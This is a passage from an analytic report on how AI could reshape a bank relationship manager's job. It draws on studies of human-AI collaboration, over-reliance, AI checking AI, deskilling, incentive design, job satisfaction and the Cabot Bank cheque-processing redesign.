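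| Feedback to junior staff | Preference, since AI's feedback can be better |
| Coordinating a team | Performance, where work gets lost between people |
| Advising a client through a sale or a crisis | The relationship itself |

Better performance is the least stable reason to keep a person in the job, because any new model can erase the advantage. Clients' preference for a person lasts longer, but it depends on their knowing whether they are dealing with one and being willing to pay for the difference. The relationship itself is the hardest part for AI to take over, but it probably takes up the fewest hours of a banker's week. Some clients also want a person to be responsible for the risk in a decision, regardless of how well they get on with that person.

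If each of the manager's 40 clients has one conversation a year in which it really matters who attends, and each conversation takes three hours including preparation, that is 120 hours a year. Nine free hours a week add up to more than 400 hours a year, so the bank would need another good use for the rest.

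## Are people better placed than AI to manage risk?

Risk management is the other kind of work that people supposedly do better than machines. The bank's relationship manager already spends 8 hours a week on it, checking whether borrowers are likely to repay. A credit check combines four tasks:

1. Spotting a risk, such as noticing that a borrower depends on one large customer.
2. Estimating it, for example by putting the chance of default at 4 per cent.
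3. Deciding how much risk to accept.
4. Answering for the result if the borrower defaults.

Researchers can test whether people or AI are better at spotting and estimating risks, because later events or expert judgment can show which was right. How much risk to accept depends on what the bank's owners want, and law and custom determine who is responsible for a loss.

### Estimating a risk with AI's help

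*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that very different tests could be compared. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

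The combination of people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answer reached 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied.

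Most of those experiments used much weaker AI than today's. The newer trials come mainly from medicine, where a doctor reading a case file does much the same thing as a banker reading a loan application. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave some physicians access to GPT-4. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on that trial with 70 clinicians, using a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case itself and then compared its assessment with the clinician's in writing. *RareLens* (2026) tests an AI system on rare diseases and counts how often the system, or a physician, handles a case successfully from start to finish.

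| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a written comparison | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Rare diseases | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The written comparison closed most of the gap with AI alone, and the remaining difference could be chance. But no group of assisted doctors scored higher than the AI did by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites reviews from this year that found doctors with AI do better on average than doctors without it, though the size of the gain varies a lot and journals may be publishing mainly the successes.

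All these tests started from a written case, after somebody had examined the patient and decided what to record. They are good evidence that a banker adds little to a strong AI system's estimate when both work from the same finished file, but much weaker evidence about who should put the file together.

### Spotting what the file leaves out

Two lists of risks are easier to combine than two estimates. If a manager finds seven of the ten risks in a loan and the AI finds eight, and they miss risks independently of each other, the combined list misses only 0.6 risks on average (10 × 0.3 × 0.2). With estimates, the bank has to settle on one number, and a worse estimate can make that number less accurate than the better estimate alone.

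*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI's medical advice on 100 cases based on questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. Specialists rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Depending on the model, AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as not recommending a test that was needed.

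The researchers then gave the cases to 101 physicians, with and without GPT-5.4. The physicians did better with AI, but they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans and scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had added everything the AI suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they or the AI did. The scoring penalised inappropriate treatment, so the combined plans would not have scored higher just because they were longer.

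The bank could copy this by having the manager and the AI each list a loan's risks, and requiring a reason for dropping any of them. The manager's list is most valuable when it includes information that isn't in the file. For example, a manager who visits a client's warehouse and sees last year's stock still on the shelves has information the AI lacks. This is a reason to spend some of the freed time with clients, even if the AI estimates the risk of default more accurately.

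### Trusting AI too much

Over-reliance means accepting AI's advice when it is wrong. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

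| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group followed bad advice about half the time. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few real products would be wrong so often. But a more accurate product may make the problem worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

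Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. According to the medical-education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its answer is harder to check. This is a problem in lending, where the bank may not find out for years whether a loan was sound.

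Agreeing with a wrong AI is not always over-reliance, though. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. They made the same mistake as the AI 93 times. In 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without its help, and in the other 12 the AI had led them away from the right answer. A bank that counted every mistake its managers shared with an AI as over-reliance would wrongly blame them for some hard cases.

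### Giving each case to the better judge

If people usually make AI's estimates worse when AI is more accurate, the bank should stop asking them to review every case and instead send each case to AI or a person, whichever is more accurate on that kind of case. Say 80 of every 100 loan applications come from established firms and 20 from new ones. AI judges 95 per cent of the established firms and 70 per cent of the new ones correctly, while the manager judges 90 and 85 per cent correctly.

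| Who judges | Established firms | New firms | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges all | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Manager judges all | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| AI judges established firms, manager judges new ones | 76 | 17 | 93 |

The manager is less accurate than the AI overall but still adds three correct decisions by judging only 20 of the 100 applications. The manager would add nothing by reviewing all 100 and always agreeing with the AI, or by judging 20 picked at random. The gain therefore depends entirely on choosing the right applications for the manager to judge.

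Researchers have seldom tested dividing a task between people and AI in advance. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did so, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The best evidence comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden. AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas for them, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. This cut the radiologists' workload by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 per cent, without raising the rate of false alarms.

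The researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, a good test of what the readers had missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with the usual two readers. The difference is only about 11 cancers in a trial of 105,934 women and could easily be chance, so we can safely conclude only that AI support was no worse. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial shows how to use radiologists' time better, not that they are unnecessary.

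In lending, borrowers with thin records are the natural cases to give to a person. On CLS Blue Sky Blog, Loaiza and Rigobon point out that AI does poorly with people whom the financial system has excluded, because it has so little data about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers what could happen if a lender's software flagged such doubtful cases to an employee. If the software wrongly recommends refusing a loan and the employee agrees, flagging the case makes no difference. If the software would have granted the loan and the employee refuses it out of prejudice, the applicant is worse off than with no human involved. Flagging helps when the employee knows something about the applicant that isn't in the data. Some employees can judge these cases better than the software, but lenders don't yet know how to identify them in advance.

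Even careful employees can count the same evidence twice. Suppose 5 per cent of similar borrowers default, so the odds are 1 to 19. The client's accounts show falling sales, which quadruples the odds of default to 4 to 19, a chance of about 17 per cent. The manager reads the accounts, then sees an AI warning based on them. If the manager treats the warning as fresh evidence and quadruples the odds again, they become 16 to 19, a chance of about 46 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) builds a general model of this mistake. It finds that when people and AI rely on mostly the same information, AI assistance is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until AI is strong enough to decide alone instead.

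### How often AI guesses

Sorting cases would be much easier if AI flagged the questions it couldn't answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed for the firm Artificial Analysis, tests this with 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as business, law and health. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

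In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put this rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives about 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B scored 8 per cent.

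The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 per cent, and a net score of 67, which is roughly its right answers minus its wrong ones. It must therefore have answered about 12 questions in 100 wrongly, more than half of the 21 it did not get right. At a rate of 4 per cent, it would have answered about one of those 21 wrongly.

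The effect on checking depends on how much the bank checks. Suppose a credit file raises 100 factual questions and AI knows the answers to 79 of them. The manager needs 5 minutes to check an answer and 15 minutes to find one from scratch.

| | AI guesses on 12 of the other 21 | AI guesses on 1 of the other 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions AI leaves open | 9 | 20 |
| Manager's minutes if nobody checks AI's answers | 135 | 300 |
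| Wrong answers left in the file | 12 | 1 |
| Manager's minutes to check every answer | 770 | 715 |

If the manager checks everything, the two models take almost the same time. The model that rarely guesses is better because the manager can reasonably skip the checks. If nobody checks, the model that guesses often saves nearly three more hours but leaves 11 more wrong answers in the file. The test measures what models remember, but a bank's system would usually have access to the client's documents, so its rate of guessing could be quite different.

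### How much risk should the bank accept?

If a standard loan earns $300 when the borrower repays and loses $10,000 when the borrower defaults, the bank breaks even at a default chance of about 2.9 per cent (300/10,300). A cautious board might set the limit at 2 per cent, and one trying to win customers might accept a few losses and set it at 4 per cent. AI could calculate what each limit would have cost in the last recession, but better forecasts can't determine which limit the owners ought to prefer. That is a good reason for people to make the decision.

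Setting the risk limit isn't a good reason to give the manager more hours, because the board can do it once a year, and applying the limit to a loan is arithmetic. That leaves the manager to handle exceptions. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes that a loan officer should keep the final say over AI's recommendations, to allow for circumstances such as a recent job change or temporary hardship, and should be able to pause the system if it proves biased. This is sensible if the officer's exceptions turn out better than the AI's recommendations would have. The bank can check by tracking the loans made as exceptions and those that followed the AI's recommendations.

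### Who answers for a bad loan?

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Professional sign-off adds a named person, such as an auditor or a structural engineer, who certifies the work and can lose a licence if it was careless. Some laws also directly require human involvement. The European Union's data protection law gives people the right, with exceptions, not to face fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats software that scores individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and requires that people can oversee and override it. Those people must also watch for their own tendency to rely on the software too much. Loans to companies mostly fall outside these rules.

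Such requirements may reflect human skill or a social choice. If they exist because people judge better, lawmakers should drop them once AI judges better, and on written medical cases it often does already. Other reasons would still apply. A borrower may want a person who can hear an appeal, and the public may want someone to punish, which is pointless with software. Vaccaro and colleagues treat legal and ethical bars to full automation as a reason to care whether AI improves people's performance, even when AI alone would score higher.

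I think most of this is social choice, which makes it durable but also easy to satisfy with little work. A law that requires a signature does not require the 8 hours of work behind it. If the bank had the manager approve 200 AI decisions a day, the manager would have less than two and a half minutes for each one and would be there mainly to take the blame.

### What a check is worth

The economic case for human risk work rests less on skill at estimating than on checking being scarce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu model an economy in which the cost of producing work with AI falls quickly but the cost of checking it does not. They write

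cost of checking = expert's pay × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but a bad loan may take years to fail, and whoever approved it carries the risk all that time. Experience makes checking faster but also more expensive. If an expert with twice the experience checks work twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs about 1.4 times as much.

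A firm checks AI's decisions only when checking costs less than it would pay to avoid the mistakes. Suppose AI approves 6 loans in every 1,000 that a careful manager would have stopped, and the bank loses $10,000 on each. Checking is worth an average of $60 a loan to the bank, or an hour of the manager's time at $60 an hour. If the bank sells nine-tenths of each loan to investors, it loses only a tenth as much, so a check is worth $6 to it, or 6 minutes. Catalini and colleagues give the complex mortgage securities sold before the 2008 crash as an example of products that spread faster than anybody could verify them.

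The researchers argue that more computing power can increase AI's output without limit, while the hours available from experienced checkers grow slowly and may shrink if juniors no longer learn the work. Firms will have to check only samples of the output, and some will skip checking where they don't bear the losses. Strict liability would change that by making firms pay for the harm. The researchers expect experts to gather in a few large companies that sell guaranteed results, so a company with enough capital to cover losses would be responsible for an outcome, rather than an individual banker.

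Their model is theoretical and includes no estimates, and its prediction for any one job depends on how fast AI improves. If a new AI system wrongly approved only 1 loan in 1,000, a check would be worth $10 instead of $60, and the bank would pay for 10 minutes of the manager's time. The bank would need six times as many loans to keep the same number of checking hours worthwhile. It might also need fewer checks if one check can cover several steps of the AI's work.

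### Can AI check AI?

Catalini and colleagues argue that using a second AI system to check the first may not remove the need for scarce human checking, because the two systems may share blind spots. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 AI-written credit memos contain a serious error, and an AI checker catches 90 per cent of errors. If the checker's failures are unrelated to the writer's, 5 bad memos get through. But if 30 of the 50 errors come from a false belief that both systems share, the checker misses all 30 and 2 of the others, so 32 get through. The bank's records would still show that a checker had approved all 32, which could make people less careful.

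Wu and colleagues found that this problem is real but partly avoidable. They had AI models review their own medical advice, review each other's, or combine several independent answers. Teams that mixed models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing themselves, probably because their errors overlapped less. Performance also depended on putting a strong model last, and some teams did no better than a single model.

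Human checkers have the same weakness. A manager who reads the AI's memo first may adopt its mistakes. If managers resisted wrong advice only as often as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, about 27 of the 50 bad memos would get through, not many fewer than with the AI checker that shares most of the writer's errors. A person's view can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their AI to assess each case independently, but saw signs in the transcripts that it had leaned towards what the doctor had written.

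The reply about shared errors is therefore a reason to use a checker whose mistakes differ from the writer's, but that checker need not be a person. The bank could mix 50 memos containing known errors in with the real ones and count how many a manager catches, how many an AI from a different company catches, and how many both miss.

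## What does a redesigned job do to skill, pay and motivation?

A redesign can make money for the bank and still leave the relationship manager with a worse job. It can also create a better job that fewer people can get. Much depends on whether AI takes over the easy tasks or the hard ones.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson (2026) show in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the jobs of accounting clerks and inventory clerks changed in opposite directions, even though computers took over a lot of rule-based work from both.

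| United States | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, leaving clerks to reconcile accounts and solve problems. After scanners and stock systems took over tracking and price calculations, workers were left mainly with counting and stocking.

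In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson turn this contrast into a model with two main assumptions. The first is that workers can do every task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that whoever holds a job must do all of its tasks that machines don't. When machines take the hard tasks, people with less expertise can do the job, so employment rises and pay falls. When machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people qualify.

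Suppose we score the bank manager's tasks from 1, which almost anyone could do, to 5, which takes years of training. Email scores 1, documents 2, client time and leading juniors 3, and credit-risk checks 5. Weighted by hours, the job averages 2.7. If AI took all the email and documents, the average would rise to 3.8. If AI took the credit checks instead, it would fall to 2.1, and somebody with no credit training could do the job for lower pay.

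AI may well estimate risk from a finished file better than the manager does, so the bank could automate the job's most expert task first. Advice to move people to higher-value work assumes that AI takes the easy tasks instead. The same program can also affect two jobs differently. Writing a memo is routine for the manager but may be the hardest thing a junior analyst does, so automating memos could raise the manager's pay and lower the analyst's. The effect on one job can also reverse over time. Autor and Thompson describe how Amazon's stock systems took the thinking out of warehouse work, while its robots may now do the lifting and leave fewer, more technical jobs.

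To test the model, they compared official task lists for 303 American occupations from 1977 and 2018. They scored a task as expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When an occupation's expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8 per cent and its employment fell by about 5 per cent, relative to other occupations. The number of tasks had a separate effect. A 10 per cent longer list went with 3.3 per cent more pay and 14 per cent more employment.

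The directions match the model, but changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth that remain after accounting for the number of tasks and type of occupation. The vocabulary test also works badly for managers, whose official task descriptions include vague phrases such as "improve efficiency", so it is a poor guide to the value of leadership and client work.

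Higher average pay in an occupation doesn't mean that anyone got a raise, because the average also rises when the least skilled clerks leave. The data are too imprecise to separate the two effects. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting jobs could also have fallen because fewer clerks with better software could do all the bookkeeping that firms wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand responds strongly to price.

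### Two managers with the same job

In Autor and Thompson's model, anyone who can judge credit can also handle clients. Freund and Mann drop that assumption and give each worker a separate skill level for each task. Automating a task then changes a worker's pay by

change in log pay = share of time the task took × (average skill at the other tasks − skill at the automated task)

plus an effect that is the same for everybody in the occupation.

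Documents take 12 of the manager's 40 hours, a share of 0.3. Suppose one manager is a strong writer, scoring 1.05 for skill at documents and averaging 0.55 at everything else, while a colleague scores 0.35 at documents and 0.85 at the rest. Both have a weighted average of 0.70, so the bank pays them the same. If AI takes over the documents entirely, the writer's log pay changes by 0.3 × (0.55 − 1.05), or −0.15, a cut of about 14 per cent. The colleague gains about 16 per cent, even though an exposure score would be the same for both.

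To estimate these skills for real workers, Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 groups and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each group. They then inferred people's skills from their jobs and wages in an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979.

Freund and Mann's results have changed between versions of their paper. In October 2025, they simulated AI taking over all processing and analysis of records. Workers who specialised in it left their jobs and lost pay, while those who were good with customers or at coordination stayed and gained. In the June 2026 version, AI automates part of many tasks and prices adjust across the economy. People who stay in jobs highly exposed to AI now have both the biggest gains and the biggest losses. Many of the losers can't avoid this by changing jobs, because the other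 jobs that suit them have lost value too. On average, moderate exposure raises pay and high exposure lowers it. They also project that social skills will earn more and analytical skills less, and that low earners will gain slightly more than high earners.

These are projections, and they depend on which tasks AI takes. The scores behind them rate information processing as the work most exposed to AI. If AI also takes a large part of routine client contact, pay for social skills may not rise. The model also keeps each person's skills fixed, so it probably overstates the losses of people who have several years to learn something new.

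The finding that people in the same job can fare very differently is more robust, because it depends only on people having different strengths and the mix of tasks changing. If the bank had all 40 managers spend their freed hours with clients, its best writers would become less valuable. It could instead have some managers prepare and check files while others see clients.

### The remainder effect

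*The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) gives another reason why pay can rise when machines take over part of a job. Automation raises output, so mistakes in the remaining tasks cost more, and employers will pay more for skill at those tasks.

Suppose a manager mishandles one loan in ten, and each loan would have earned the bank $300. At four loans a week, the mistakes cost the bank an average of $120, so halving them is worth $60 a week. If AI lets each manager handle eight loans, halving the mistakes is worth $120. The focus mechanism, by contrast, comes from having more time for each remaining task.

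Bessen and colleagues looked for this effect in American job advertisements. They treated a jump in the share of a firm's vacancies that went to software developers as a sign that the firm was building a large new system. After 5,759 such jumps, firms asked for more specific skills and offered 8.7 per cent more pay for comparable jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, the rise was 9.1 per cent for non-routine thinking jobs, the closest group to the bank's manager, and firms also advertised fewer jobs that needed no degree.

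The comparison is fairly careful, since it sets firms that automated earlier against firms that automated later, and a similar jump in hiring engineers had no such effect. But the figure covers offers to new staff, not raises for existing ones, and a firm that reorganised at the same time could have raised both its hiring standards and its pay. The advertisements date from 2014 to 2019, before ChatGPT. Chatbots in Denmark had almost no effect on average earnings, so a bank that only hands out a new tool should not expect an 8.7 per cent rise.

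Bessen and colleagues also describe American cotton weavers in the nineteenth century. As machines took over more of their tasks, each weaver tended more looms, and a slow repair held up more cloth. Pay rose substantially. New weavers learned on the job and took about a year to quadruple their hourly output.

### Who trains the next manager?

Junior bankers also learn by working. An analyst who drafts credit memos learns to read accounts, and years later can tell when a memo is wrong. If AI drafts every memo, the bank saves the analyst's hours but may run short of people who can check the AI.

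In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models experts who can give routine work to machines or novices. Experts who are skilled enough give all of it to machines, even if the novices would work for free. Suppose a manager can handle ten loans a week with AI but only seven with an unpaid junior. At $300 a loan, choosing the junior costs the bank $900 a week. The training might be worth more than that to the junior over a career, but few juniors could pay $900 a week for a job. The bank also has little reason to pay for the training if a competitor can then hire the junior away.

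Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, estimate how less learning could affect the American workforce. In their model, people build skills by doing tasks that demand more than they can already do, so they learn less when AI makes tasks easier. In the middle of three scenarios for AI progress, average pay still rises by 28 per cent, and the ratio between high and low wages falls by 24 per cent. People can therefore lose skill and earn more, as long as they can use the AI. But average pay rises by only 0.3 per cent when the model includes the greater difficulty that less skilled workers have in adopting AI.

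Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin measured lost learning more directly in an experiment for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software developers to complete coding tasks using a programming library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code for them. The study covered one short session, so it doesn't show whether the assisted group would have caught up.

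Experienced people may lose skill too. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, from 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help experienced doctors spot precancerous growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI, 1,443 in all. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the drop. Still, a fall that size within months is worrying.

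The bank could preserve some practice by having each analyst write one memo a fortnight before seeing the AI's version. That memo would cost $90 at $30 an hour, compared with $50 for the program. The extra $40 and the manager's time to comment would be well worth spending if the analyst became able to check the other memos.

### What the bank can count

The analysts also need the manager to coach them, and the manager may have good reasons not to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a flat salary can work better than a bonus.

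Suppose the bank pays managers a $30 bonus for each finished memo. When a memo took three hours, writing earned the manager an extra $10 an hour. If the AI drafts the memo and the manager needs only an hour to check and finish it, the bonus comes to $30 an hour. Coaching still earns no bonus, so a manager who spends an hour coaching now gives up $30 instead of $10, even though the bank hasn't changed its bonus scheme.

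Suppose also that an extra memo is worth $70 to the bank before the bonus, and an hour of coaching is worth $90 because it prevents later mistakes. The bank gains $360 a week if the manager spends all nine free hours on memos, and $810 if the manager spends them on coaching. A manager who cares about the juniors may coach them anyway, but the bonus discourages it.

The bank could reward coaching, lower the memo bonus or give the two tasks to different people. Holmström and Milgrom recommend dividing tasks this way when some are much easier to measure than others. Rewarding coaching is the hardest of the three options to get right. If the bank paid for each coaching session or client visit, it would probably get many short ones. Judging managers on how their juniors perform a year later would be better, though slow and affected by luck.

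### When acceptable work becomes easy

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show how AI can make a job worse even if it takes over none of its tasks. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only a little easier, and that the employer sees the result but not how much care the worker took.

Say a client earns the bank $220 if things go well and nothing if they don't. Careful work always succeeds, and careless work succeeds half the time. Careful work costs the manager effort worth $80 and careless work costs $20. The manager will be careful only if

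bonus − 80 ≥ half the bonus − 20

which requires a bonus of at least $120. Now suppose AI cuts the effort costs to $75 and $5. The bonus has to rise to $140, although both kinds of work have become easier, because careless work has become so much more tempting. If the manager's alternative elsewhere is worth $10, the bank's options are as follows.

| Job | Pay | Bank keeps | Manager's pay minus effort |
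|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no AI | $120 | $100 | $40 |
| Careless, no AI | $30 | $80 | $10 |
| Careful, with AI | $140 | $80 | $65 |
| Careless, with AI | $15 | $95 | $10 |

The bank offers the careful job without AI, but with AI it does better to pay $15 for careless work, and both sides are worse off than before. The bank might prefer that nobody had the AI, but managers can start using it on their own. Fahn and colleagues find that the harm can spread, because workers are more willing to accept bad jobs when there are fewer good ones elsewhere.

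The result depends on the assumption that AI helps careless work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues support it with studies in which weaker workers gain most from AI, but those studies measure output, not the effort careful work takes. If the AI mainly made checking easier, the gap in effort would shrink and the careful job would cost less to offer. The bank can also reduce the gap by detecting careless work more often.

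### Tasks that people enjoy

People also do some work because they like it. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models workers who add unpaid time to the tasks they enjoy. An employer can set a minimum of paid time for each task, but can't stop workers from spending longer on the ones they enjoy. The employer therefore has an extra reason to automate enjoyable tasks, which Gans calls a containment motive.

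A manager who loves writing might polish memos for hours when the bank would rather have a shorter memo and a better-prepared meeting. The bank could then buy memo software partly to stop the polishing, even if the software saved little money. Gans shows that the bank does not get the extra hours at a discount, because the wage bill is the same under either kind of hourly contract when both lead to the same use of time. Payroll records do not include these hours, so two jobs with the same payroll can involve different amounts of work.

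Gans finds that the problem goes away if the employer can pay a salary for a complete, agreed mix of tasks. Banks already pay managers salaries, but few banks could specify or enforce the whole mix. A bank should therefore ask which tasks its managers enjoy before it chooses what to automate, because it could otherwise automate the tasks that keep them in the job.

### When only the hard work is left

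Psychologists have studied what makes work satisfying for much longer than economists have studied AI. In the 1970s, Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed the job characteristics model. It covers five features of a job: the variety of skills it uses, whether the worker completes a whole piece of work, how much the work matters to others, how much freedom the worker has, and how clearly the work itself shows the worker how well it is going. They combined ratings from 1 to 7 into a score:

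motivating potential = average of variety, wholeness and importance × freedom × feedback

The ratings below are invented for three versions of the manager's job.

| Version | Variety | Wholeness | Importance | Freedom | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| More client work | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Mostly checking AI | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 18 |

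Losing the easy tasks therefore improves the job if the hard ones are varied and important and the manager decides how to do them, but makes it worse if the manager spends the day approving drafts and learns only years later which loans failed. Hackman and Oldham also expected enriched work to motivate people less if they lacked the skill for it or had little wish to develop, so a good writer who dreads client meetings may not enjoy the second version. Later research found that adding the five ratings predicts satisfaction about as well as multiplying them, so the direction of the drop to 18 is reliable but its size is not.

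The job characteristics model leaves out how hard people have to work. Robert Karasek's 1979 model combines the demands of a job with the worker's control over how to meet them. High demands with little control cause strain. High demands with a lot of control make what Karasek called an active job, in which people learn and develop. *Job Strain as a Risk Factor for Coronary Heart Disease*, a 2012 study by Mika Kivimäki and colleagues, pooled data on nearly 200,000 Europeans and found that people in high-strain jobs had a 23 per cent higher risk of the disease. Those jobs may also differ from others in ways that affect the risk. There is better evidence that demands and control each have an effect than that control cancels out the harm of high demands.

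In the old week, the manager spent 20 of the 40 hours on email and documents, much of it easy work that could wait until a tired afternoon. If all nine freed hours go to clients, 32 of the 40 hours need full concentration: 17 with clients, 8 on risk, 4 with juniors and 3 checking AI. Under Hackman and Oldham's model, this week could be more motivating than the old one, but Karasek's model would predict more strain if software booked a client into every gap in the diary.

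The bank could reduce the job's demands and give the manager more control by leaving three of the nine hours unscheduled. Demanding work would fall to 29 hours, and the manager could decide when to prepare, rest or follow up. At $60 an hour, the three hours would cost $180 a week, or about $9,000 a year, which could easily be less than the cost of replacing a manager who leaves.

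## What happened when organisations redesigned jobs?

In the mid-1990s a large American bank introduced the same technology in two departments of one building and ended up with opposite kinds of job. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied the bank, which they call Cabot Bank, in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, using 25 interviews over 15 months and the bank's records of pay and output. A camera photographed each cheque as it passed through a sorting machine, and software read the amount, so clerks no longer had to pass paper to one another or type in every amount. Managers still had to decide who should do the remaining tasks.

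### One technology on two floors

The downstairs department processed 2.8 million cheques a day. Each proof machine operator used to remove the staples, type in the amounts and make sure the deposits added up. By 1999 the software could read the amounts on 57 per cent of cheques. Managers divided the remaining work into three jobs: preparing the cheques, typing in the amounts the software couldn't read, and finding out why a deposit didn't add up.

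The upstairs department dealt with the 3 per cent or so of cheques that needed individual attention, for example because the customer had cancelled them or didn't have enough money to cover them. Each clerk handled only one kind of problem. If a customer who was short of cash wrote several cheques and then cancelled them, three clerks might each have to find the same piece of paper. The bank sometimes charged the customer two fees by mistake. When managers asked the clerks what irritated them, the clerks said they wanted to divide the work by customer instead. The bank then made one clerk responsible for all the problems on each account.

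| | Downstairs | Upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs before | One broad job | Several narrow jobs |
| Jobs after | Three narrow jobs | One broad job |
| Staff before | 67 per million cheques | 650 per 65,000 problem cheques |
| Staff after | 53 | 470 |
| Hourly pay before | $10.03 | $10.64 |
| Hourly pay after | $9.51 to $11.00, plus bonuses for fast typists | $13.50 |

Both redesigns make sense given how the tasks depended on each other. Once clerks could see any cheque on a screen, they could pass work to one another with almost no effort, which made it cheaper to use specialists. This was the main consideration downstairs, where the tasks formed a weak bundle because removing staples teaches a clerk nothing that helps to explain a faulty deposit. Upstairs, the tasks formed a strong bundle. A clerk who saw a cancelled cheque could expect a mistaken overdraft on the same account, so it made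 sense to keep the tasks together.

Managers' preferences also mattered. The vice-president in charge of the upstairs department wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs", while the downstairs managers followed a template from the company that sold the equipment. Some other banks bought the same technology but kept their upstairs jobs narrow. Autor and colleagues suspect that the broader job will prevail in the long run, but acknowledge that too little time had passed to tell.

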